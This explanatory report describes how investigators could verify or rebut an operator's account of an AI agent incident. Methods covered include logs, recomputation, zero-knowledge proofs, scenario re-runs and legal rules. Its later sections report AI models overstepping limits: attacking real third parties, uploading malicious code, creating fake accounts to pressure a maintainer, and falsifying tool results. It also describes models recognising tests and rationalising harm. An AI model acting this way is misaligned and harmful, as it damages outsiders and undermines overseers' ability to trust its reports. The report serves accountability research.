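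Receipts could also support a denial through compute accounting. The operator adds up all the work its receipts describe and compares the total with what its chips could have done. If the two match, and the receipts also cover idle time, those chips had no capacity left for undeclared work.

The match has to be extremely close to rule out one agent. Suppose an operator has 1,000 chips and accounts for 97% of their time in a 30-day month. The missing 3% is 21,600 chip-hours, enough to keep nearly four eight-chip servers busy all month. That gap may be acceptable for a treaty about training runs on thousands of chips, but the agent in the 14:05 case might have needed only a few seconds of computing to write its command.

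Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same accounting from outside the chips, with sensors that measure power use and other physical signs of activity, so the operator could keep its existing chips. The researchers concede that such estimates are imprecise and suit cases where a small share of undeclared work does not matter much.

FlexHEGs also can't track what happens to a result after it leaves the chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for security flaws, where the device cannot detect whether someone intends to fix the flaws or exploit them.

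According to the forum post *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and an early prototype worked in a demonstration that month. The post adds that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written and that progress seemed to have stalled. Petrie and colleagues expected the full system to take several years. Early versions might rely on locks, seals and cameras, and would inherit some of the weaknesses researchers have found in current secure chips.

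### Undeclared machines

Like an attestation report, each of these devices covers only its own machines, so a firm could still run the same model on an undeclared server. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared machines out of scope.

How serious the problem is depends on who has the weights. In the 14:05 case the firm rents its model, so a technician who secretly ran a second copy of the agent on a laptop would still have to send requests to the developer, whose records might show them. If anyone could download the model, the technician could run it on a separate machine and leave no trace with the developer.

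Most research on finding such machines concerns large data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how much harder smaller facilities are to detect, assuming nobody is hiding them. It measures a facility's size by the number of H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, it contains.

| Size | Approximate power use | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building this small |
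| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 100 kilowatts | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

One program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every facility above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones. A server with eight H100s would use only about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so there is no realistic chance of finding it through satellite images or electricity records.

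An alternative is to track AI chips from the factory onward, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues for because secret data centers may not be reliably detectable. Tracking new chips is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think much of the rest could be traced, but that roughly a million might remain unaccounted for.

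A tracking system would probably not cover a single server. The strictest of the proposed AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would start monitoring at 16 H100s. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics cards, which can run many smaller models.

Baker and colleagues would also rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with employees. These methods need no new hardware and could expose a hidden data centre, because it takes many people to build and run one. They are less promising for a single server set up by one technician, because they depend on how many people know about it and how loyal those people are.

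Petrie and colleagues instead propose preventing undeclared machines from running the model. A flexHEG device could encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. If the model had never existed unencrypted outside such devices, an ordinary server could not have run it, and the operator would only have to account for the approved devices. This would be the strongest hardware evidence against a hidden copy, but it would not work for models that are already public or whose weights have ever leaked. Shavit warns that people can copy a trained model's weights undetectably and run them on consumer chips.

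## Recomputing logged outputs and proving them in zero knowledge

A recorder can preserve a machine's inputs and outputs, but it can't show that the machine's software would have produced those outputs. Recomputation tests this by running the same software again on the logged inputs. The method comes from research on distributed systems, where computers work together even though their owners may not trust one another.

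### Answering a false accusation

Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, combined recomputation with tamper-evident logs. Their system works like this:

1. Each computer, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives.
2. When a node sends a message, it attaches a signed hash of its log, which commits it to having logged that message. The recipient discards any message without a valid signature. It confirms receipt with a signed hash of its own log.
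3. Other nodes act as the node's witnesses. They collect its signed hashes and regularly ask for its log. If the node has changed an entry or kept two versions, the log won't fit all the hashes.
4. The witnesses run their own copy of the node's software on the logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs. Any difference exposes the node as faulty.

The system guarantees that no correct node, meaning one that follows its program, ever exposes another correct node. Nobody can therefore produce valid proof of misbehavior against a correct node. A node that fails to answer comes under suspicion, but it can clear itself by answering later.

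The design rests on six assumptions:

- The software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same outputs.
- Messages between correct nodes eventually arrive if the sender keeps trying.
- Nobody can break the hash function.
- Each node has a signing key tied to its identity, and nobody can forge its signature.
- The witnesses have a reference copy of the software.
- At least one of the node and its witnesses is correct. Without this, misbehavior may go undetected.

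PeerReview had to be built into each program. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) extended the method to unmodified software by running it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer within a real one. The program that manages the virtual machine logs every input that could change the outcome, with its exact timing, so that a later replay runs the same way. An investigator doesn't have to trust this program. If the machine's owner tampers with it and the machine then misbehaves, either the log will not match the signed hashes or the replay will fail. If the machine was not faulty, no audit will report a fault and no valid evidence against it can exist.

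Haeberlen and colleagues tested this on the video game Counterstrike. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums and found that an audit would detect them all, although cheaters might be able to redesign 22 of them to escape detection. Recording lowered the game's frame rate by 13% and produced about 148 MB of compressed log an hour.

If the cloud host in the 14:05 case had followed PeerReview's second rule, it would have ignored any delete command that arrived without a signed hash of the sender's log. Whoever sent the command would have committed to logging it, and the host would have kept the signed hash as proof.

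The guarantee covers only a node's claim that it followed its program. Haeberlen and colleagues note that a machine will pass the audit even if it triggers a bug in its software. A clean audit can therefore show that an agent ran as built, but not that it was uninvolved in the incident.

### Recomputing a model's reply

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the rule always picks the highest-scoring token. Above zero, it also uses random numbers, which the software generates from a starting number called the seed. In principle, the same weights, input, settings and seed always give the same reply.

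An examiner could check a logged reply as follows:

1. Obtain the weights and confirm their hash.
2. Load the full input the model had, including its instructions, the conversation and any tool results.
3. Apply the logged settings and seed.
4. Give the model the input and the logged reply together, and compute its scores at every position in the reply.
5. Compare the token the model would have chosen at each position with the one in the log.

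Because the examiner feeds the logged reply to the model, a small early difference does not invalidate every later comparison. The check also takes less computing time than writing the reply did. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that a model often processes existing text three to five times as fast as it writes new text.

Many logs don't contain enough to recompute the model's output. The assistant OpenClaw, for example, does not keep the full context the model had when it acted. In the 14:05 case, the firm rents its model, so it would need the developer to run the check or give an examiner the weights.

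### Why the same model gives different replies

PeerReview's first assumption, determinism, fails for most language model services. Computers store fractions and very large numbers in a rounded form called floating point, and the rounding depends on the order of operations. In the usual format, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model adds up long lists of numbers to compute each token's score, so a different order can change the score slightly. If two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one scores higher.

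*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that a model can give different outputs for the same input mainly because the batch size varies. The batch size is the number of requests the server processes together, so it depends on how many other customers are using the service at that moment. Software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A common explanation is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave identical results every time.

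The lab asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

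The lab then replaced the software that adds up numbers with versions that add them in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one, which is a 62% slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown from 62% to about 34%. Its version also accepts a seed for each request, so replies can be repeatable at temperatures above zero.

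An operator that uses such software can offer an exact match as evidence, but only if it turned the software on before the incident. The examiner also needs the same software versions and the same type of hardware, because the software does not remove differences between GPUs.

Without the fix, an honest firm's transcript may fail an exact comparison because the server was busier at 14:00 than during the test, and a dishonest firm may blame rounding for a line it changed.

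### Checks that tolerate small differences

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids exact matching by storing a fingerprint of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to a reply. After every 32 new tokens, the software takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer, because rounding affects large numbers least. It packs them into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. The examiner later recomputes the activations from the weights and the logged text.

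The check allows small differences in the recomputed values. At the usual precision, it fails if more than 38 of the 128 values differ in their exponent, which gives a number's rough size, or if the finer differences are too large. Ong and colleagues tested honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, and the worst had 28 exponent mismatches. When they secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one telling the model to praise tacos, there were at least 67. The check produced no false alarms and no misses in any of these tests. The tests across GPUs used 400 prompts, so by the rule of three the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 0.75%.

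The result with altered prompts matters after an incident because a fingerprint could reveal that the operator's log omits an instruction. But Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt and slight retraining of the model are much harder to detect.

A more serious weakness for a disputed transcript is that TOPLOC is poor at detecting an invented reply, though it is good at detecting a swapped model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a fingerprint shows only that a text and a set of activations fit together, so a provider could get a perfect score for a reply that the model never generated. In the 14:05 case, an invented reply is a greater worry than a swapped model.

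Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of each token. Many services pick the token i with the highest value of

z_i = score_i + T × g_i

Here T is the temperature and g_i is a random number that the seed determines. The examiner, who knows the seed, can compute the same random numbers. The test then measures the gap

d = z(examiner's choice) − z(logged token)

If the two tokens are the same, d is 0. If rounding caused the difference, the two tokens probably had similar z values, and d is small. Suppose someone changed "delete" to "list" in the firm's log, and the examiner computes a z of 14.0 for "delete" and 6.5 for "list". Then d is 7.5, which would be very hard to attribute to rounding.

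More than 98% of tokens matched between provider and examiner when they shared a seed. But if 2% of tokens differ independently, an honest 300-token reply has only about a 0.2% chance of matching completely, so the test has to average the differences over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report how many tokens the test needed to separate honest from altered setups well, while allowing false alarms in 1% of honest batches.

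| What differed from the claimed setup | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Weights stored with 4 bits each | 100 to 500 |
| Wrong seed | 100 to 500 |
| The model's working memory for earlier text stored with 8 bits per number | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, for one model run on mixed types of GPU | Not reliable with the standard score |

The first three rows are for two models with eight billion weights each. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, but it has the same weakness as TOPLOC when the text is invented.

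A 1% false-alarm rate is low for a customer checking whether a provider is cutting corners, but it is more of a problem in a legal dispute. If an examiner separately tests forty transcripts from an honest firm at that rate, there is about a 33% chance that at least one will fail.

These experiments also focused on changes that affect all of a provider's output, while a firm hiding a deletion would need to change only one command. The closest test was a simulated sampling bug that picked 1% of tokens without using the model's scores. Token-DiFR detected it fairly easily on Llama 3.1 8B, but averaging the gaps worked poorly on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps fixed this. An examiner in the 14:05 case should do the same, and look closely at the lines that could have contained a command.

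TOPLOC and DiFR both require the model's weights. Anyone can run these checks on a model with public weights, but only the developer, or someone it trusts, can run them on a model with secret weights.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference. A zero-knowledge proof of inference can show that a reply came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. The method has four steps:

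1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it does not reveal them, and the developer can't later switch to different weights without detection.
2. The server runs the model, then describes the computation as a huge set of equations that link the input, the weights, every intermediate result and the reply.
3. It produces a proof that all the equations hold. The proof contains answers to random challenges, which the server can't choose. Extra random values hide the weights.
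4. Anyone with the commitment, the input, the reply and the proof can check them, even years later.

Random challenges make the check much faster than repeating the computation. Suppose the server returns C as the product of two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use more elaborate tests of this kind, in which the checker has only commitments to the tables.

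zkLLM, from 2024, was one of the first systems to do this for large language models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls it a milestone and puts its limit at 13 billion weights. For a model of that size, Karvonen and colleagues report 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through the model. Ong and colleagues describe the 803 seconds as the time to check the proof, but this is probably a mistake. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) ran zkLLM on a model with seven billion weights and needed only 2.36 seconds to check the result.

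In November 2026, several much faster systems appeared. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a third system, which is the work of an independent researcher despite its name.

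| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Are the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | About 220 seconds for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 18.8 MB per request | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 450 seconds | 8 MiB | Intended, but part of the argument for this is unfinished |

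FlashProve is the best of these for a secret model, because it handles by far the largest model and still hides the weights. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, which helps explain the speed. The FlashProve figures come from Solberg, except the time, which is calculated from a reported speed of 111 tokens a second on one GPU. Most of the tokens counted in that speed are input to the model. By default, each proof checks only the next token, which has to be the model's top choice. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete.

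Sable proves more about each reply, covering every token, the rule for when to stop and, at temperatures above zero, the random choices. The seed for those choices depends partly on a number from the client, so the server can't choose it alone. Checking the proof takes about 19 seconds on one processor core. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model, so Sable is better suited to public models.

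Proofs still add a large overhead to inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that FlashProve's overhead is 70 to 95 times that of ordinary inference. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. No large service would accept that for all its traffic, but an operator could keep its logs and prove only the replies that somebody later disputes.

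This works only if the operator was already serving a version of the model whose outputs the proof system can prove. Floating-point results depend on details such as the batch size, so both FlashProve and Sable replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard set of texts, Sable's version made the same top choice as the original Qwen2.5 model at 86.3% of positions. For FlashProve, the match was 91 to 93%. A long reply from an ordinary server would almost certainly differ somewhere from the whole-number version's output, so the operator could not prove it afterward. Song is trying to remove this obstacle with proofs for unmodified floating-point services, but the main result so far is for a very small model.

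*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a faster method. The server commits to all the intermediate values, then reveals only those along a path through the network, together with the weights involved. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with minutes of proving for zkLLM, and checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB. A developer that wants to keep all its weights secret could not use this method, and checking one path gives less assurance than checking the whole computation.

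### The firm's transcript

Suppose the firm in the 14:05 case hands over a transcript with four replies from the model. The developer recomputes all four, or proves them in zero knowledge, and they match. This is good evidence that the developer's model gave those replies to those inputs, so it largely establishes which model the firm was using and makes it very unlikely that someone edited a reply. If none of the replies contains a request for an immediate or scheduled deletion, the firm's account is more credible.

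The developer can also use recomputation to rebut a false accusation. If the customer produces a reply in which the model supposedly ordered the deletion, the developer can rerun the model to check whether it would have written that reply. The result is convincing only if both sides accept the input and the seed. At temperatures above zero, a model can give many different replies to the same input, so without the seed an examiner can say only that a reply was unlikely.

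The inputs are harder to verify than the replies. The transcript includes what the cloud host returned when the agent read the database's settings, and nobody can recompute that, because the database no longer exists. PeerReview has the same limitation. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which an examiner could detect only with outside information. Accountable virtual machines partly solve this by keeping the sender's signature with each message from the network. If the host had signed its answer, the investigator could check that the firm had not changed it. The investigator would still have to trust the firm about any result from the firm's own machine.

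A log can pass recomputation even if it contains a false tool result. Recomputing the replies of OpenAI's agents would probably not have exposed the tool calls they falsified, because the models had actually received the false results. An invented conversation would also pass if the firm had obtained real replies to it from the model. An outside timestamp or the developer's own records could show whether the conversation took place before the complaint.

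A matching reply also doesn't show what the firm's software did with it. That software is an ordinary program, so an accountable virtual machine could in principle record and replay its execution to show which commands it sent. The published test covered only a video game running on single-core virtual machines.

If a reply doesn't match, the investigator should look for innocent explanations first. The log may lack part of the input, or the developer may have retired that version of the model or moved it to different GPUs. A few mismatches between nearly tied tokens, scattered through the text, are probably due to rounding. A large gap exactly where a command should be is much more suspicious.

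None of these methods can find a run that the firm did not log, because the examiner starts from the log. Even if every logged transcript matches, the firm could have run the model at another time without logging it, or on a machine it did not declare.

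## Re-running the situation to see what the system does

If the firm in the 14:05 case never logged the run in question, an investigator can't recompute it, but can still put the same model in a copy of the situation many times and count how often it does what the customer alleges. Unlike a recomputation, a re-run has no original output to match, and the outcome may vary between runs.

To test the support agent, an examiner could set up a dummy database, open a ticket about slow queries, supply a working token and let the agent handle the ticket. If the agent deletes the database in 30 of 100 runs, the customer's accusation becomes much more believable. If it never does, that gives the firm's denial some support, though probably less than the firm will claim.

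### A tendency is not an event

Either result describes a tendency, so it resembles character evidence about a person. Under Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally can't use a person's character to prove that they acted in line with it on a particular occasion. Rule 406 does allow evidence of habit, a regular response to a specific situation. Re-runs can come closer to habit than to character, because the examiner can repeat one specific situation hundreds of times with copies of the model that don't remember the earlier runs, which would be impossible with a human defendant. But if the model deletes the database in 30% of re-runs, they can't show whether it did so on the day of the incident.

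A low rate can mislead because an investigation starts only after something unusual has happened. Suppose the agent deletes the database in 1% of re-runs, and the chance that the customer's own script would delete it that afternoon was 0.1%. Both were unlikely, but if they are the only possible causes, one of them happened, and the agent is ten times as likely as the script to be responsible. That puts the probability that the agent did it at about 91%. The agent's rate must therefore be compared with the probability of the other explanations, and re-running the agent provides no information about the script.

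### Resampling from the real transcripts

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a large set of experiments of this kind. The company already knew that its models were responsible and wanted to learn why they had acted as they did. One of its methods was resampling:

1. The researchers cut off an incident's transcript just before an important decision.
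2. They left the text as it was or edited it, for example by adding a sign that the target was real.
3. They had the model continue from there many times. When they wanted several steps, another Claude model made up the tool results, so nothing reached a real system.
4. A language model judged whether each continuation contained the harmful action, and the researchers compared the rates with and without the edit.

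During the PyPI incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. If that belief explained the upload, evidence that the internet was real should have made the model more careful. Anthropic tested this at the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When signs of a real system were added, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from 11%. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations with or without the added signs.

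The uploads by the original route ended only when the model was told outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated route in 22% of continuations. When a reminder of the permitted targets came immediately before the model's next step, the model stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when it had taken three steps since the reminder.

Experiments like these can test an operator's excuse. If the firm in the 14:05 case says its agent would never touch a database without permission, an examiner can vary the permission and see whether the behavior changes. The behavior did change for Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another of the incidents. The model acted against the company in about 69% of replays of the original text. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, and in most of those replays the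 model only read data. With a note from the operator, the rate fell to zero.

Another result shows that what a system usually does in re-runs can be very different from what it originally did. An unreleased research model broke into a third party's system, recognized the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When the researchers replayed that moment and allowed up to ten further actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays. An investigator with the re-runs but not the transcript would have concluded that the model almost certainly continued the attack.

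Anthropic warns that its edits and made-up tool results can't perfectly reproduce the original environment. When a replay starts late in a transcript, the system may also misbehave partly because earlier misbehavior is already in the text. A more basic problem for a disputed denial is that replay depends on the firm's transcript. If the firm's agent deleted the database in an unlogged run, there is no transcript to replay, and if the firm edited the transcript, every replay starts from the edited version.

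### Recreating the whole situation

Anthropic also built complete simulated exercises in which the model started from scratch. In one, the model had to find hidden data, and the only solution lay outside the systems it was allowed to attack. Another AI model, the auditor, simulated the internet. The researchers counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted a malicious file, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

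The high rate for Mythos 5 fits its behavior in the PyPI incident, but the company is cautious about the numbers. The auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce. The exercise was also a simulation, and in every severely harmful run the model had written that the situation was fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but described the people as bots or actors. A model that attacks after correctly concluding that nobody can get hurt is less worrying than one that wrongly convinces itself of this on the real internet, and the exercise can't fully distinguish between them.

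### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, re-ran an incident from its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on July 28, 2026. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the most severe case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

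Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. Because about four in five of the original runs included no such actions, a single re-run could easily have made the model look innocent.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took advantage of the summaries that models write during long tasks. When a run outgrows the amount of text a model can process, the model summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The experiment had four steps:

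1. The researchers produced a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They removed wording such as "persona", which misdescribed real people as part of the exercise.
2. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with made-up tool results and no internet access. They did this 25 times for each of nine versions of the summary, or 225 times per model.
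4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 began to answer more than half the time that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It kept attacking anyway, even with all 16 statements, when it continued in every run, counting those in which it only prepared a further attack. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs.

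To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 different simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The table compares their results with those from Anthropic's exercise.

| Model | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's exercise | Attempted delivery in AISI's 100 scenarios |
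|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not tested | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 0% |

Mythos 5 did worst in both tests, but their figures for the newer Claude models differ widely. Definitions explain part of the gap, because faking an identity was enough to count in Anthropic's exercise. Opus 4.8 also ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs in the AISI test, so its true rate there may be higher. In a dispute over Mythos 5.1, the operator could accurately cite 0.3% and the victim 33%.

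### Why a low rate is weak evidence of innocence

According to UK AISI, testing whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what it can do. One reason is that the model may recognize the test. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended). The newer Claude models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have become better behaved or just better at noticing tests.

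The absence of such remarks doesn't show that a model was unaware of being tested. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 an open-ended question about the purpose of the exercise, it identified the exercise as an alignment test in 45% of its answers.

Re-runs can also overstate the rate, because a model may attack more often if it decides that its surroundings are fake and that an attack will hurt nobody. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be higher than it would be on real systems.

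The recreated situation may also lack whatever triggered the behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The original runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left time for obstacles that would not arise in a short test. In the 14:05 case, the trigger might have been an error message from a database that no longer exists.

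Sometimes a clean result shows only that practical barriers deterred the model. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical barriers rather than harm or scope. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models like this could attack more often when attacks are easier.

The number of runs also limits what a clean result can prove. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or somewhat higher if runs of the same scenario tend to end alike. At a support desk with 500 tickets a day, a 1% rate would mean five deleted databases daily.

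Sometimes nobody can re-run the exact model, as with the one OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack, and a similar model is a poor substitute. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of that attack on eight of its ordinary models, including Opus 4.8, and none of them attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. If an operator had used the variant but given investigators the ordinary version, the re-runs would have cleared the variant unless somebody checked the hash of the weights.

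### The model's own account

An investigator can also ask the model what it did. But a model's weights normally don't change during a run, so a copy questioned later knows only what the investigator shows it about the incident. Its answers are therefore closer to an interpretation of that evidence than to a memory of what happened.

The reasoning a model wrote at the time can also mislead. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It concluded instead that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their tasks even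 when this could cause harm.

The company had good reason to change its mind. It took each tool result from the PyPI incident, removed the surrounding text, and showed it to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real only three times, or for about 1% of its actions.

The model's answers also changed with the timing and wording of the question. Shortly after it committed to the upload, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible effect on real systems, but almost none did by the time it published the package. Telling the model that nobody running the test would read its answer raised the rate of such admissions from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56% of cases and stopped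 or scaled back its actions in only 7%.

Pointed questions can also lead a model to confess. Claude Opus 4.7 initially answered 75% of the time that it had permission to attack the real company's system. When the researchers asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that it had none. It was right, but a model that concedes so readily might also confess to something it had not done.

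A model's statements about what it would do are little better. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their main comparison frequently continued the attack even in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. For three of the six, this gap between answers and actions largely disappeared when the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real. An investigator should give very little weight to a statement by the firm's support agent that it would never delete a customer's database.

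Anthropic also examined the activity inside the model with interpretability tools, one of which turns that activity into written descriptions. At 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts.

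A model's reasoning can still help investigators decide where to look, but they need other evidence to confirm what they find. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have understood their incident without the model's reasoning, although they had no clear way to verify it.

### The access investigators need

In July 2026 METR set out what outside researchers would need to investigate such incidents properly. The Decoder gives the list:

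- The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations.
- Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident.
- Interviews with staff.
- The ability to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to learn how often similar incidents occurred during training.
- For an even deeper investigation, ablation tests, which remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes.

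METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

AISI's researchers had part of this access. They could run the models and read their full reasoning, but they lacked information about the training. So they could only hypothesize that training had favored convenient conclusions that help a model finish its task.

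Anthropic could test part of this explanation because it had the training materials. It took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it on a wider set of exercises that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. An outsider could not have run this experiment without the company's help.

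The customer in the 14:05 case would have far less of what it needs to re-run the situation. It might be able to rent the same model from the developer, but it would not have the firm's instructions, settings or software, and the developer could retire the model before the dispute reached court.

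## How courts and regulators weigh an operator's records

The customer in the 14:05 case may not be able to re-run the firm's agent, but it can sue, and a court can order the firm to hand over its records. How much those records have to show depends on who carries the burden of proof.

In a US civil case, the customer normally has to show that their account is more likely true than not, so they lose if the evidence is evenly balanced. The firm doesn't have to prove that its agent was uninvolved. If the cloud host's log makes it 90% likely that the agent sent the delete command, an empty search of the firm's transcripts lowers this to 47%, just short of what the customer needs, if the search would detect such a command 90% of the time. At a detection rate of 50%, it lowers the probability only to 82%. Juries don't work with exact figures, but a court's acceptance of the firm's detection rate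 without checking it may decide the case.

Some rules shift part of this burden to the operator, or penalize it for not having records it should have kept.

### Logging and incident reports under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, which uses the system. Other laws can change the six-month minimum.

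The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but Article 12 mostly leaves their content open. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the logs must record when each use started and ended and who checked the result. Article 12 does not require the logs to be tamper-evident, and nobody has to show that they are complete.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. Under the Act, these are mainly AI used for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. A support agent for databases is in neither group, so the firm in the 14:05 case could probably keep no logs without breaking these articles.

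The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed purposes and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

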